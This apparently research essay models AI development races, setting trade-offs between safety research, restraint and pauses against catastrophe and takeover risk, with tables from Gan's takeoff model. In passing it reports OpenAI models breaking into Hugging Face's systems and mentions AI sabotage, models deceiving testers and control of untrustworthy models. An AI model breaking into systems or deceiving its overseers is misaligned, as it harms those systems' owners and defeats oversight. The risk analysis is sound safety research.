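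Publishing can still be worthwhile, because a catastrophe at the rival would also ruin the publisher. Suppose the rival is willing to give up only two months. On its own, it would spend 1.5 months on research and half a month on restraint, for a total of 0.35. With free published methods, it would reach 0.5. Extra restraint by the publisher would reduce the danger only from its own models, because the rival can't copy a delay the way it can try methods from an alignment paper.

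### Protection that outlasts the payment

Suppose the developer needs 0.3 units of protection this year and again next year. Restraint delays the developer by three months each year, or six in total, because the protection ends when the developer stops holding back. Research delays the developer by 1.5 months once, provided that the methods still work on next year's models. Research therefore causes half as much delay as restraint over one year and a quarter as much over two. A one-year schedule leaves out research's larger advantage over two years, which matters more to a developer that expects a long race.

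In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI adopted safety measures whose benefits last for different lengths of time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It spent the time hardening its research systems and testing them with simulated attacks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI also began to monitor its riskiest work, which increases the compute used for that work by about 20 percent. The two-week pause was a one-time delay, and some of the hardening should last. The monitoring uses extra compute for as long as it runs and gives no protection once it stops.

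When protection accumulates, its timing matters as well as its amount. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares plans under which a company's customers give up the same share, 11.5 percent, of the AI services they would otherwise get during the takeoff period. If safety research receives a constant 14.8 percent of compute, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. If more of the safety research comes early, it falls to 51 percent, although every capability level arrives on the same date in both plans. This gain depends on the assumption that safety knowledge neither fades nor loses value as models get stronger.

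That assumption does not fit evaluation, which Gan counts as safety research. Even a model with separate shares of compute therefore merges two levers whose effects last for different lengths of time.

### What rivals can see

A developer may also choose the lever that takes more time because its rival can see it. To get 0.3 units of protection, the developer can give up 1.5 months of its lead for research or three months for restraint. Suppose the rival responds to restraint by holding back for two months itself, but does not respond to research because it cannot tell how much the developer is doing. Restraint then shortens the developer's lead by only one month and is the better choice, but a merged model would predict research.

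Safety research is hard to observe even from inside a company. Anthropic has disclosed more than most. In its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposes that the public should be able to track how AI companies allocate compute, and it gives a snapshot of its own figures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, and research and development led by AI used about 12 percent.

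The 6 percent figure is rough. As Gan points out, it covers a single week and relies on best-effort labels, and Anthropic's securities filing describes compute as one pool, which the company does not plan workload by workload. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same post, relays the company's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share does not measure safety effort as a whole. Safety research could have a small share of compute and a much larger share of staff.

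The safety share also depends on which compute total it is measured against. The filing implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If the rest had all gone to research and development, safety work would have taken a little over 4 percent of the company's compute, close to the 5 percent that Gan assumes for a company at full speed. Some of the rest served free users, so the safety share was probably lower.

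In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote to safety research 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 20 percent of today's stock equals 1.25 percent of the stock two years from now. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers asked for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These percentages don't measure quite the same thing, so a rival could not safely use them to rank the companies.

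Outsiders can count publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses a language model to classify 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind based on their titles. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, seemed to be rising slightly at DeepMind, and was clearly falling at Anthropic. But the fall may only mean that Anthropic had begun to publish more about its products, as the author acknowledges. The method also gives a short post as much weight as a major project. A rival that relied on this count could wrongly conclude that Anthropic was cutting its safety research.

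Restraint, too, can be hard to see. Few outsiders could have identified OpenAI's two-week pause in training if the company had not announced it.

### Rules that bind one lever

Suppose a regulator requires every developer to get at least 0.4 units of protection from restraint. The developer in the example still needs 0.5 units in total, so it cuts its protection from research to 0.1 and loses 4.5 months instead of 3.5, without becoming any safer. A merged model would predict no effect, since the developer already had more than 0.4 units of protection in total. If the regulator instead required 0.3 units from research, nothing would change, because the developer was already doing that much.

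Real commitments and proposals target different levers. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models and to have independent auditors assess their controls. Gan notes that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to verify a limit on the compute companies use for capability research. In its example, capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. Most of the freed compute therefore goes to customers, and the protection the limit provides depends largely on the delay it causes.

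A rule that requires more safety research can also have different effects depending on where the compute comes from. In Gan's calibration, adding a little safety compute to the plan with a constant 14.8 percent for safety removes 25 percent more cumulative hazard if the compute comes from capability research instead of from customers. The extra safety research is the same in both cases, but taking compute from capability work also slows development. This gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level, though it also means more time spent at each dangerous level. In the calibration, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure, but it might not if safety research were much less productive.

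### Research that also makes models more capable

Some projects provide both protection and speed. For example, a better automated checker for AI-written code can catch sabotage, but it can also give the next model better feedback during training, which speeds up the arrival of a stronger model. A merged schedule could subtract this extra speed from what the developer gives up for protection, but the stronger model may also need more protection. If the checker adds 0.1 units of protection while the stronger model raises the need from 0.5 to 0.6, the developer has moved ahead in the race and is no safer.

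Capability work can also affect safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report an argument for racing that relies on alignment research needing capable models. If it does need them, the resources required for each level of protection would fall as the capability frontier advanced, and a developer that held back would need more resources for its research.

Safety tests can also confuse the two. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on standard safety tests (benchmarks) with their general capabilities. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with both capability and training compute, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one. This shows that some safety scores can rise without any safety research, not that safety research makes models more capable. AI models and tests have changed since 2024, but the problem also affects older evidence that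 race models rely on. Jensen and colleagues, for example, cite early results on safety and compute that come from safety benchmarks. If those benchmarks mostly tracked capability, their race model counts gains from building stronger systems as gains from safety spending.

Anyone who writes a rule limiting capability research has to decide how to classify projects that serve both capabilities and safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy to draw exactly. They would rather count harmless work as capability work than let real capability work escape the limit. The simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but then companies could not use their remaining compute for safety.

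Dean and Larsen count any work with capability benefits as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This rule makes it harder for companies to relabel capability research as safety research. It also gives a company at its limit a reason to drop a project that serves both aims and do pure safety work instead, even when the mixed project would give more protection.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* estimates how much this uncertainty could raise the probability of catastrophe when a regulator has to fix the shares of compute before knowing how safety research works. Gan tries 13 possibilities. In the ten where safety work does not advance capability, the regulator's choice comes within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest catastrophe probability that a fully informed regulator could reach with the same kind of rule. In the three where safety work does advance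 capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points, depending on how strong Gan assumes that effect is. The gap arises because safety work that speeds up development makes the rule less of a burden on customers than the regulator expected, and an informed regulator would have used that slack to require more safety research. In the case with the 5.9-point gap, learning in advance whether safety work advances capability would remove the gap, but learning whether safety research is unusually unproductive would not reduce it.

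## Does slowing down reduce risk by itself?

Rivals complicate the case for slowing down, so suppose for now that a developer has none. Nobody else will build the dangerous model while it waits. Whether slowing down makes catastrophe less likely then depends on where the danger comes from and what improves in the meantime.

### State hazard and step hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the main distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard is danger from having a model of a given capability in existence. A model in use can act against its developers' intentions on any day it runs, so this danger builds up with time. Step hazard is danger from moving to a more capable model, whose properties nobody knows yet. It builds up with progress, whatever the speed. (Bostrom wrote of "step risk", and the philosopher Toby Ord later preferred "transition risk", as Binder (2021),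 in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, points out.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer plans three steps up in capability and will spend six months at each new level. Each step adds 0.05 to the cumulative hazard and each month adds 0.01. The total is 3 × 0.05 + 18 × 0.01 = 0.33, which gives a 28 percent chance of catastrophe. At half the speed, the developer takes the same three steps but spends 12 months at each level, or 36 months in all. The total rises to 0.51, which gives a 40 percent chance. Slowing down increases the risk in this example because it adds months of exposure without making the models or the steps any safer.

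A developer that stops for good after the first step, rather than slowing down, avoids the risk of the other two steps, but its existing model still adds 0.01 a month. After 28 months, its total risk reaches 0.33, the same as for the developer that went at full speed. This comparison relies on the generous assumption that all danger ends once the third level is complete.

### The case for going faster

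*Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), applies the distinction to technology as a whole. In its first model, the hazard depends only on the current level of technology, so the cumulative hazard is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time at each level, so it makes survival more likely if technology eventually becomes safe, even when the next few levels are more dangerous than today's. If technology never becomes safe, catastrophe eventually happens at any speed. Permanent stagnation also leads to catastrophe, because a constant positive hazard accumulates without limit.

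Step hazard is modeled separately, with the monthly hazard rising as some power of speed. Crossing a stretch of technology twice as fast takes half the time, so the effect on the total hazard for that stretch depends on the exponent. If the exponent is 1, the monthly hazard doubles but lasts half as long, and the total stays the same. If it is 2, the monthly hazard quadruples and the total doubles. If it is below 1, going faster lowers the total.

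They also argue that a richer society will give up more consumption for safety, so growth leads people to start reducing the danger sooner. The newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But the gains from speed can be small. In one example from the earlier version, a sudden jump ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from roughly 65 percent.

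2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, treats Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper as a case against pausing in general, which goes too far for AI. The paper's main argument considers speeding up all technologies together, including both vaccines and pathogens, but an AI developer can slow one technology while others continue to advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a counterexample in which safeguards improve over time, independently of the technology being accelerated.

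In that example, the hazard at time *t* is technology multiplied by (1 + *t*)<sup>−2</sup>, where the second factor represents safeguards. If technology grows like (1 + *t*)<sup>0.5</sup>, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If technology grows like (1 + *t*)<sup>1.5</sup>, the cumulative hazard is infinite and nobody survives, because safeguards improve no faster than in the first case.

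The case for speed depends on whether safety improves as capabilities advance or as time passes. For AI, much of the improvement could come with time, if researchers keep working on safety while capabilities stay the same.

### Gan's takeoff model

Gan's model of a single developer includes both kinds of hazard. Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end.

The developer's compute doubles every six months regardless of what the developer does. At full speed, the developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the remaining 45 percent for customers.

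How fast capability research moves the frontier depends on its compute and on the quality of the models that help with it. Quadrupling the compute doubles the speed. Models at the end of the takeoff period make research ten times as fast as models at the start, for the same compute. Together, growing compute and better models raise research speed 28-fold over 18 months, so the developer covers the upper half of the scale in about the last three months. They also reduce the effect of any limit on research. Halving the developer's research share delays the end of the takeoff period only from 18 to 22.1 months, because a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later levels.

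Safety research builds up safety knowledge, *S*, which starts at zero and rises by 0.086 a month at the usual share of compute. Half of this learning needs no compute set aside for it, since a developer also learns from watching the models it already runs. The hazard is then

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e<sup>−*S*</sup>

The first term in the brackets is the state hazard per month, and *h*(*F*) rises with capability. The second is the step hazard, where *k*(*F*) is the danger per unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by speed gives a monthly rate. Each increase of 0.69 in safety knowledge halves both terms.

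The scenario relies mainly on three judgements that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026: an 18-month takeoff, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and a fall in that chance to about 40 percent under a "safety-case regime", in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan fits the speed of research to the 18 months, the overall level of hazard to the 75 percent, and the safety yield to the 40 percent. To use the 40 percent figure, he represents the regime in the model as a 12-month pause at the start, with compute held constant. That representation is his own assumption, as are the equal split between state and step hazard at full speed and the concentration of danger near the end.

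Other people put the danger much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. Neither estimate is for an 18-month takeoff at full speed, so both are only rough substitutes. Gan reruns the scenario at 25, 10 and 5 percent by shrinking every hazard in proportion. A delay that helps at 75 percent therefore still helps at 5 percent, but it removes less danger.

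### Slowing down without learning anything

Now suppose safety research produces no knowledge. Then *S* stays at zero, and slowing down can change only how long the developer spends at each level.

Compute floors, which are minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, can slow a developer. Gan sets them so that capability research gets 7.7 percent of compute instead of 50, and the takeoff period lasts 30 months instead of 18. The total step hazard does not change because the developer crosses the same range of capability, but the total state hazard rises because it spends longer at every level. The chance of catastrophe goes up by 5.4 percentage points.

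A lag on research models does more harm. This rule makes a developer wait some months, 21 in Gan's version, before using a model for its own research. It slows research most when the frontier has recently moved fastest, which is late in the takeoff period. It therefore adds months when state hazard is highest, and raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points.

The size of these increases depends on how the danger at full speed is split between the two hazards. Compute floors would change nothing if it were all step hazard, while the same equations imply an increase of nearly 10 points if it were all state hazard. Gan's figure of 5.4 assumes an equal split, and no evidence favours that split over another.

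The next table shows how the effects shrink when the danger at full speed is lower. The 75 percent column gives Gan's results, and the other columns apply his proportional scaling to those results.

| Change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, with no learning | 75% at full speed | 25% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | +5.4 | +3.7 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| Lag on research models | +16.8 | +15.6 | +7.3 | +3.9 |
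| 12-month pause at the start | −4.7 | −2.7 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| 12-month pause from month 15 | +7.7 | +5.5 | +2.5 | +1.3 |

Gan gets these figures by resetting the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75 percent chance of a fatal outcome when research produces no learning. If he switches off learning but leaves the hazards alone, that chance rises to 99.6 percent. No rule then changes it by more than half a percentage point, though every rule still moves it in the same direction.

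### Why an early pause can still help

A year-long pause at the start lowers the risk, even though nobody learns anything during it, because compute quadruples in that time. When the developer resumes with its usual research share, it does research twice as fast as it would have at the same level without the pause, and it is still about 35 percent faster at the end of the climb. The climb takes a little over 11 months instead of 18.

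Waiting adds very little risk at this stage. The first model's state hazard is about 0.00235 a month, so twelve months add 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. The quicker climb afterwards subtracts 0.201, because the developer spends less time with the dangerous later models. The net change is −0.173, which corresponds to the 4.7-point fall in the table.

When a year-long pause starts later, developers hold a more dangerous model for that year, and there is less of the takeoff left for the pause to shorten. Holding the model adds risk, and shortening the takeoff reduces it. These effects cancel out for a pause that begins at month 12.8, and a pause that begins later raises the risk. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the break-even month moves to 30, and the reduction in risk from pausing at the start falls to 2.3 points.

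The result depends on danger rising steeply with capability and on compute continuing to grow. If state hazard were the same at every level of capability, even an early pause would do harm, because the developer would still finish about five months later than at full speed. A developer that stops improving its products might also earn less and buy fewer chips, so compute would grow more slowly during the pause than Gan assumes.

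### The compute overhang

The growth in compute that makes this pause look good is also the basis of a standard argument against pausing. According to this argument, chips pile up while nobody uses them for capability research, creating a compute overhang, and capability jumps when the pause ends. Gan cites the AI Futures Project, which fears that if countries agree to leave chips idle, takeoff could be very fast when the deal lapses, and Bostrom, who counts an overhang among the dangers of pausing.

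A jump does no harm in Gan's model because he makes step hazard exactly proportional to speed, which corresponds to an exponent of 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Crossing a level 35 percent faster raises the monthly step hazard by 35 percent but shortens the crossing in proportion, so the total step risk stays the same. This proportionality may not hold in practice, because a team that moves through several generations of models in a few weeks has less time to notice that something went wrong with the first.

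Gan does not calculate the effect of a higher exponent, but it can be worked out from his equations. Suppose step hazard grows with the square of speed, and full speed still carries 75 percent. The year's pause then adds about 0.287 of step hazard during the faster climb, more than the 0.201 of state hazard it removes, so the chance of catastrophe rises by about 2.7 percentage points instead of falling by 4.7. The pause stops helping once the exponent passes roughly 1.6, and nobody has measured the exponent.

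A developer can also avoid the jump by using an eighth of its compute, instead of half, after a year's wait. It then follows its original path exactly twelve months late. This removes the overhang, but it also removes the quicker climb, which was the only benefit of pausing without learning. The 0.028 of extra exposure remains and raises the chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 points, so a pause like this reduces risk only if people learn enough during it to outweigh that increase.

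### What a month of pause is worth

Suppose that safety research works and that the developer resumes its original pace after a pause. Whether one more month of waiting lowers the risk then depends on three quantities. The first, *m*, is the safety knowledge gained in that month. The second, *A*, is the cumulative hazard between now and the end of the takeoff period. The third, *w*, is the hazard of standing still, which is the state hazard of the current model after allowing for existing safety knowledge.

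A month of learning lowers every later hazard by a fraction of about *m*, so it saves about *m* × *A*. Step hazard stops during the pause because nobody is building a stronger model, but state hazard continues, so the month costs *w*. The value of a month is therefore

value = *m* × *A* − *w*

At the start of the takeoff period, with the usual amount of safety research, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. The first month of a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 2.9 percentage points.

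Later months of the same pause save less, because earlier months have already removed part of the hazard ahead. Gan shows that the exposure in later months shrinks at the same rate as the savings, so a 12-month pause is worth about 7.5 times as much as its first month. The full pause lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511, and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent.

Gan chose the yield so that this pause would give 40 percent, so the figure does not independently confirm that pausing works. The formula is more useful for showing how the result changes with the pause's start date and how much learning a pause needs to be worthwhile. The next table applies his equations to pauses that begin at different points on the full-speed path.

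| Pause begins | Hazard still ahead | Saved by a month's learning | Exposure in the month | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Month 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value reaches zero at month 15.9. By then, the current model is dangerous enough that another month of using it adds more risk than a month of research can remove.

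At the start, very little learning is enough. A pause breaks even if a month of research removes 0.17 percent of the later hazard, about a fiftieth of what Gan assumes. At month 15 it has to remove almost 5 percent, well over half of his figure. Someone who thinks safety research is ten times less productive than in this scenario should still favour an early pause over none, and should oppose a late one. (The argument changes if the developer has a rival, or if the research would not apply to later models.)

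If full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the first month of waiting is worth 0.024 instead of 0.117. At 10 percent it is worth 0.009, and at 5 percent 0.004. The value stays positive because the benefit and the exposure shrink together. But losses outside the model, such as customers going without products, do not shrink with them, so the case for waiting is much weaker at 5 percent.

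The low value of late pauses also depends on the assumption that danger ends with the takeoff period. Gan's paper on the three companies justifies this assumption on the grounds that a top-expert-level AI still under control could help align its successors. If the danger continued past that period, the remaining hazard would be larger at every date and knowledge gained near the end of the period would protect people for longer, so late pauses could be worthwhile.

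### Two other accounts of waiting

Gan presents his condition as a version of one that Binder and Bostrom had already used, in which a developer weighs the safety gained by waiting against the dangers of waiting. Binder and Bostrom include more among those dangers than the state hazard of the developer's own model.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. This is consistent with Gan's result, because a gamble can be worth taking today and still be worth postponing if the odds will be better next month. In the 75 percent scenario, the other losses from waiting would have to reach 0.117 a month for the first month of pause to be a mistake. In the 5 percent scenario, about 0.004 a month would be enough, or roughly 5 percent a year. Binder also worries that selfish actors who value their own survival would accept riskier gambles than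 humanity should, so a developer acting alone could stop waiting too early.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary mortality. People alive today will die without some drastic advance in medicine, so with every month of delay, some of them lose their chance at a much longer life. On this view, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many settings of the model, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

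By Gan's figures, the first month of a pause prevents more expected deaths than would occur from ordinary mortality during that month. Roughly 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or about 0.06 percent a month. In his main scenario, the first month of pause raises everyone's chance of surviving the takeoff period by 2.9 percentage points, and even in the 5 percent case it adds about 0.4 points. This comparison leaves out much of what Bostrom counts, including how people discount the future and how good their lives would be, but it suggests that someone who cares only about people now alive should still want an early pause if safety research is anywhere near as productive as Gan assumes.

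The harder disagreement is about when to slow down. Bostrom wants to move quickly toward advanced AI and be ready to slow down in the final stages ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), whereas in Gan's main case the best time to pause is at the start. One reason to wait is that safety research may go better with stronger models to study. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the developer also moves its capability compute into safety research. If research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period, the best time to start the pause is still month 0. If half of all safety knowledge becomes useless as models advance, the best start is month 2.1, but waiting until then gains almost nothing. Waiting makes a larger difference only if both are true, in which case the best start is month 9.2 and the chance of catastrophe is 27 percent instead of 30.

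Gan's test leaves out another reason for a late pause. Bostrom's pause comes before full deployment, and a powerful model that a few researchers study in isolation may be much less dangerous than the same model in use around the world. Gan assigns one state hazard to each capability level, however many people or systems can reach the model. If isolation cut that hazard to a tenth, a month's pause at month 17 would add about 0.018 of hazard instead of 0.183, and the pause would be worth taking. Whether isolation works that well for a model that can deceive its testers depends as much on security and evaluation as on timing.

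In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances. But Bostrom was not looking for the schedule with the lowest risk of catastrophe. In a post on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned to analyse that question too but set it aside because the text was already too long.

### What else time can provide

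In Gan's model, the developer learns only from its own safety research and its own AI systems, and the rest of the world does nothing with the extra months. In reality, others could use that time even if the developer discovered nothing about alignment. Legislatures could pass laws, and regulators could hire people who understand the technology. Companies that run power grids or hospitals could repair the weaknesses that a hostile AI would exploit. Governments could negotiate an agreement and build the means to check that others keep it.

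These preparations enter the pause formula in the same way as safety knowledge, as long as they make later models less dangerous. If they removed 1 percent of the later hazard each month, a month's pause at the start would be worth about 0.01 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.012, even with no safety research. That is a tenth of Gan's figure, but it is positive, and it does not depend on growing compute to speed up the climb afterwards.

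The same preparations are a poor reason to pause late. At month 17 they would save less than 0.007 a month, compared with 0.183 of exposure to the model already running. Governments also tend to act once a danger is visible, and in this scenario most of the visible danger arrives in the last three months. They may therefore not yet see a reason to use the time an early pause gives them.

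## What should the time gained by slowing down be used for?

A developer that pauses capability research frees a large part of its compute, half of the total in Gan's scenario. The AI Futures Project has proposed, among other options, a pause in which all compute serves customers. Amodei wants developers to spend the time on safety work. The two pauses are hard to tell apart from outside because neither produces a stronger model, but in Gan's calculations the remaining risk differs greatly between them.

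### Three ways to spend a year

Suppose a developer pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period and then follows its original path a year late. Without the pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If the developer gives all its compute to customers during the pause, it still learns about safety at half the usual rate by watching the models it already runs. If it keeps its usual safety research, at 5 percent of compute, it learns at the usual rate. If it moves the freed compute into safety research, safety research's share of compute rises to 55 percent and the developer learns 2.16 times as fast as usual.

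| Use of compute during the pause | Share for safety research | Learning, relative to usual | Chance of catastrophe | A pause stops helping at month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to customers | 0% | 0.5 | 57% | 14.8 |
| Usual safety research | 5% | 1 | 40% | 15.9 |
| Freed compute to safety research | 55% | 2.16 | 15% | 16.7 |
| Everything to safety research | 100% | 2.74 | 9% | 16.9 |

(Gan gives most of these figures. The 57 percent and the date in the last row follow from his equations.)

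Learning rises much more slowly than compute:

learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

A developer that puts all its compute into safety research uses 20 times its usual safety compute but learns only 2.74 times as fast. Raising safety research's share of compute from 5 to 55 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe by 25 percentage points. Moving the remaining 45 percent from customers to safety research lowers it by only 6 more.

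The gap between the pauses depends on what share of learning needs no dedicated compute, which nobody has measured. If that share were nine tenths instead of half, the same equations would give a 43 percent chance of catastrophe for the pause that serves customers and 33 percent for the one that moves the freed compute into safety research. The results also depend on the starting risk. If full speed carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the pause with extra safety research would reduce it to about 3 percent.

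For a single developer, restraint and safety research at first make each other more valuable, because the knowledge gained in a pause is the learning rate multiplied by the length of the pause. A developer that puts 55 percent of its compute into safety research learns as much in five and a half months as it would in a year at its usual effort. Once restraint and research have together cut the later hazard to about 37 percent of its original level, so little danger is left that more of one makes the other less valuable.

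The developer can also lose the benefit of a pause after it ends. If it returns to its usual research share, its extra compute lets it partly catch up with its old schedule, which leaves less time for learning. A developer that only served customers during the pause and then caught up would finish the takeoff period with slightly less safety knowledge than if it had never paused. If the freed compute goes to safety research instead, catching up after a similar pause raises the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to 20 percent.

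### Racing shortens the time with each model

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same connection by considering faster development. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, each new generation of models replaces the last in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study each generation or use it as an assistant. As a result, they know less about safety when AI reaches any given level of capability.

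In Gan's equations, 18 months of learning at the usual safety effort cuts the final model's hazard to 21 percent of what it would be with no safety knowledge. If the developer reached the same model in nine months, the figure would be 46 percent, more than twice as high. To make up for the lost time by learning twice as fast, a racing developer would need nine times its usual safety compute, or 45 percent of all its compute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead expect competition to draw people and AI labour out of safety research.

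Their argument also weakens the claim that racing helps because alignment researchers need capable models to study. Researchers may well need such models, in which case a month of research achieves more once models are stronger. But a developer that goes twice as fast gets half as many months with each model. Safety depends on how much researchers know when a dangerous model arrives, not on how much they know by a particular year. The need for capable models is a better argument for Bostrom's plan of hurrying at first and pausing late than for racing.

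Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that much safety research is of little use to a developer that cannot stop. This applies to tests for deception or hidden goals. It also applies to methods for getting safe work out of an untrustworthy model, because most researchers expect those methods to fail above some level of capability.

### When waiting is enough

In Gan's model, a developer can learn faster by spending more. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which knowledge comes only with time. Two states compete to deploy a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the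 race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, its enmity towards the other. At the top level of knowledge, a state can deploy without any risk of disaster.

A state with no rival would always wait for the top level, because waiting has no downside for it in this model, but a state with a rival may not. Suppose both states are at the middle level and plan to wait. Each will lose half the time, so at an enmity of 0.3 each has an expected loss of 0.15. In one of the paper's examples, the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, a 45 percent chance of winning, and a 50 percent chance of achieving nothing. A state that tries it once therefore has an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.125. That is less than 0.15, so the state stops waiting. With these chances, two evenly matched states are both willing to wait only if enmity is 0.2 or lower.

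Stafford and colleagues find that a hostile state slightly behind its rival can be the most reckless, because cutting corners is its best hope of winning. In their model, states cannot shorten the wait by spending more on safety. If AI worked this way, a pause in which all compute went to customers would waste nothing. The model also leaves out any danger from systems already in use, which makes late pauses so harmful in Gan's scenario. It probably fits a weapon that a state can keep in storage better than an AI model with millions of users.

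### A cap on danger and a limit on delay

A regulator may want to promise both that the monthly hazard will never exceed a cap and that no level of capability will arrive more than a certain number of months late. The cap protects the public, and the limit on delay keeps a foreign rival from taking the lead. Gan works out when a regulator can keep both promises, assuming someone can measure the hazard.

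He sets the limit at 12 months, the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up. He sets the cap at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. With no safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month. (A hazard can be higher than 1 because it is a rate. At 2.82 a month, catastrophe would arrive after about 11 days on average.) The developer has to bring this hazard below the cap in time:

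knowledge needed = ln(2.82 ÷ 0.0492) ≈ 4.05

fastest learning = 2.74 × 0.086 ≈ 0.236 a month

shortest time = 4.05 ÷ 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

time available = 18 + 12 = 30 months

If the safety yield is lower than Gan assumes, the shortest time grows in inverse proportion. It reaches 30 months when the yield is about 57 percent of his figure (17.2 ÷ 30). Below that, no schedule can keep both promises. The true minimum yield would be higher, because this calculation assumes that every chip goes to safety research for all 30 months, leaving none for building the model.

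If the regulator enforces the cap anyway, development takes longer. Gan simulates a rule that slows the developer whenever the hazard reaches the cap and moves the freed compute into safety research. If safety research yields as much as he assumes, the rule delays development by exactly the 12 months allowed. At half that yield the delay is 25 months, and at a quarter it is 52.

The cap can also increase the total danger, because a developer may spend many extra months just below it. At half the yield, the cap raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 82 percent. This result depends on Gan's choice to rescale the hazards so that the chance at full speed stays at 75 percent. Without the rescaling, the cap lowers the chance from 94 to 88 percent, but the delay grows to almost 33 months. Even a developer that kept both promises could run a large total risk, since a hazard that stayed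 at the cap for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

### Learning first

One plan comes close to the 57 percent minimum. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its compute into safety research and builds nothing stronger. It then follows its original path a year late. By then, following that path takes only an eighth of its compute, so the other seven eighths can stay in safety research.

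This plan fulfills both promises if the safety yield is at least 69 percent of Gan's figure. The required yield is above the minimum mainly because the last step of development adds step hazard to the state hazard. The two together are twice the state hazard alone, so the developer needs 4.74 units of knowledge instead of 4.05. At a yield of 69 percent, the developer gains 1.96 units in the first year and 2.78 in the following 18 months. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at that yield and 2 percent at the full assumed yield. For yields between 57 and 69 percent, Gan can't offer a plan that works or rule one out.

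The plan depends on whether what researchers learn from the first model still protects people from the last one. If half of that knowledge is useless by then, the required yield rises to 107 percent of Gan's figure, so learning first would fail even if safety research were as productive as he assumes.

### Who gives up the compute

Customers get nothing for 30 months under this plan. Gan values the services customers get by the square root of the compute they receive and the quality of the models. By that measure, they lose all of the value over the first two years but only 13 percent over five years, because services after the takeoff period are so much more valuable. If a full-speed takeoff lasted 36 months, customers would wait until month 48 and lose 43 percent over five years.

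Better evidence about the safety yield would reduce how much customers lose under these promises. If the regulator could be sure the yield was at least as high as Gan assumes, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss to customers would start with 7.5 months of learning. The developer would then give 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety research and 39 percent to customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent over five years, though still about half over two years, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent. A company that had no customers for months, let alone two and a half years, would struggle to keep buying chips as fast as either plan assumes.

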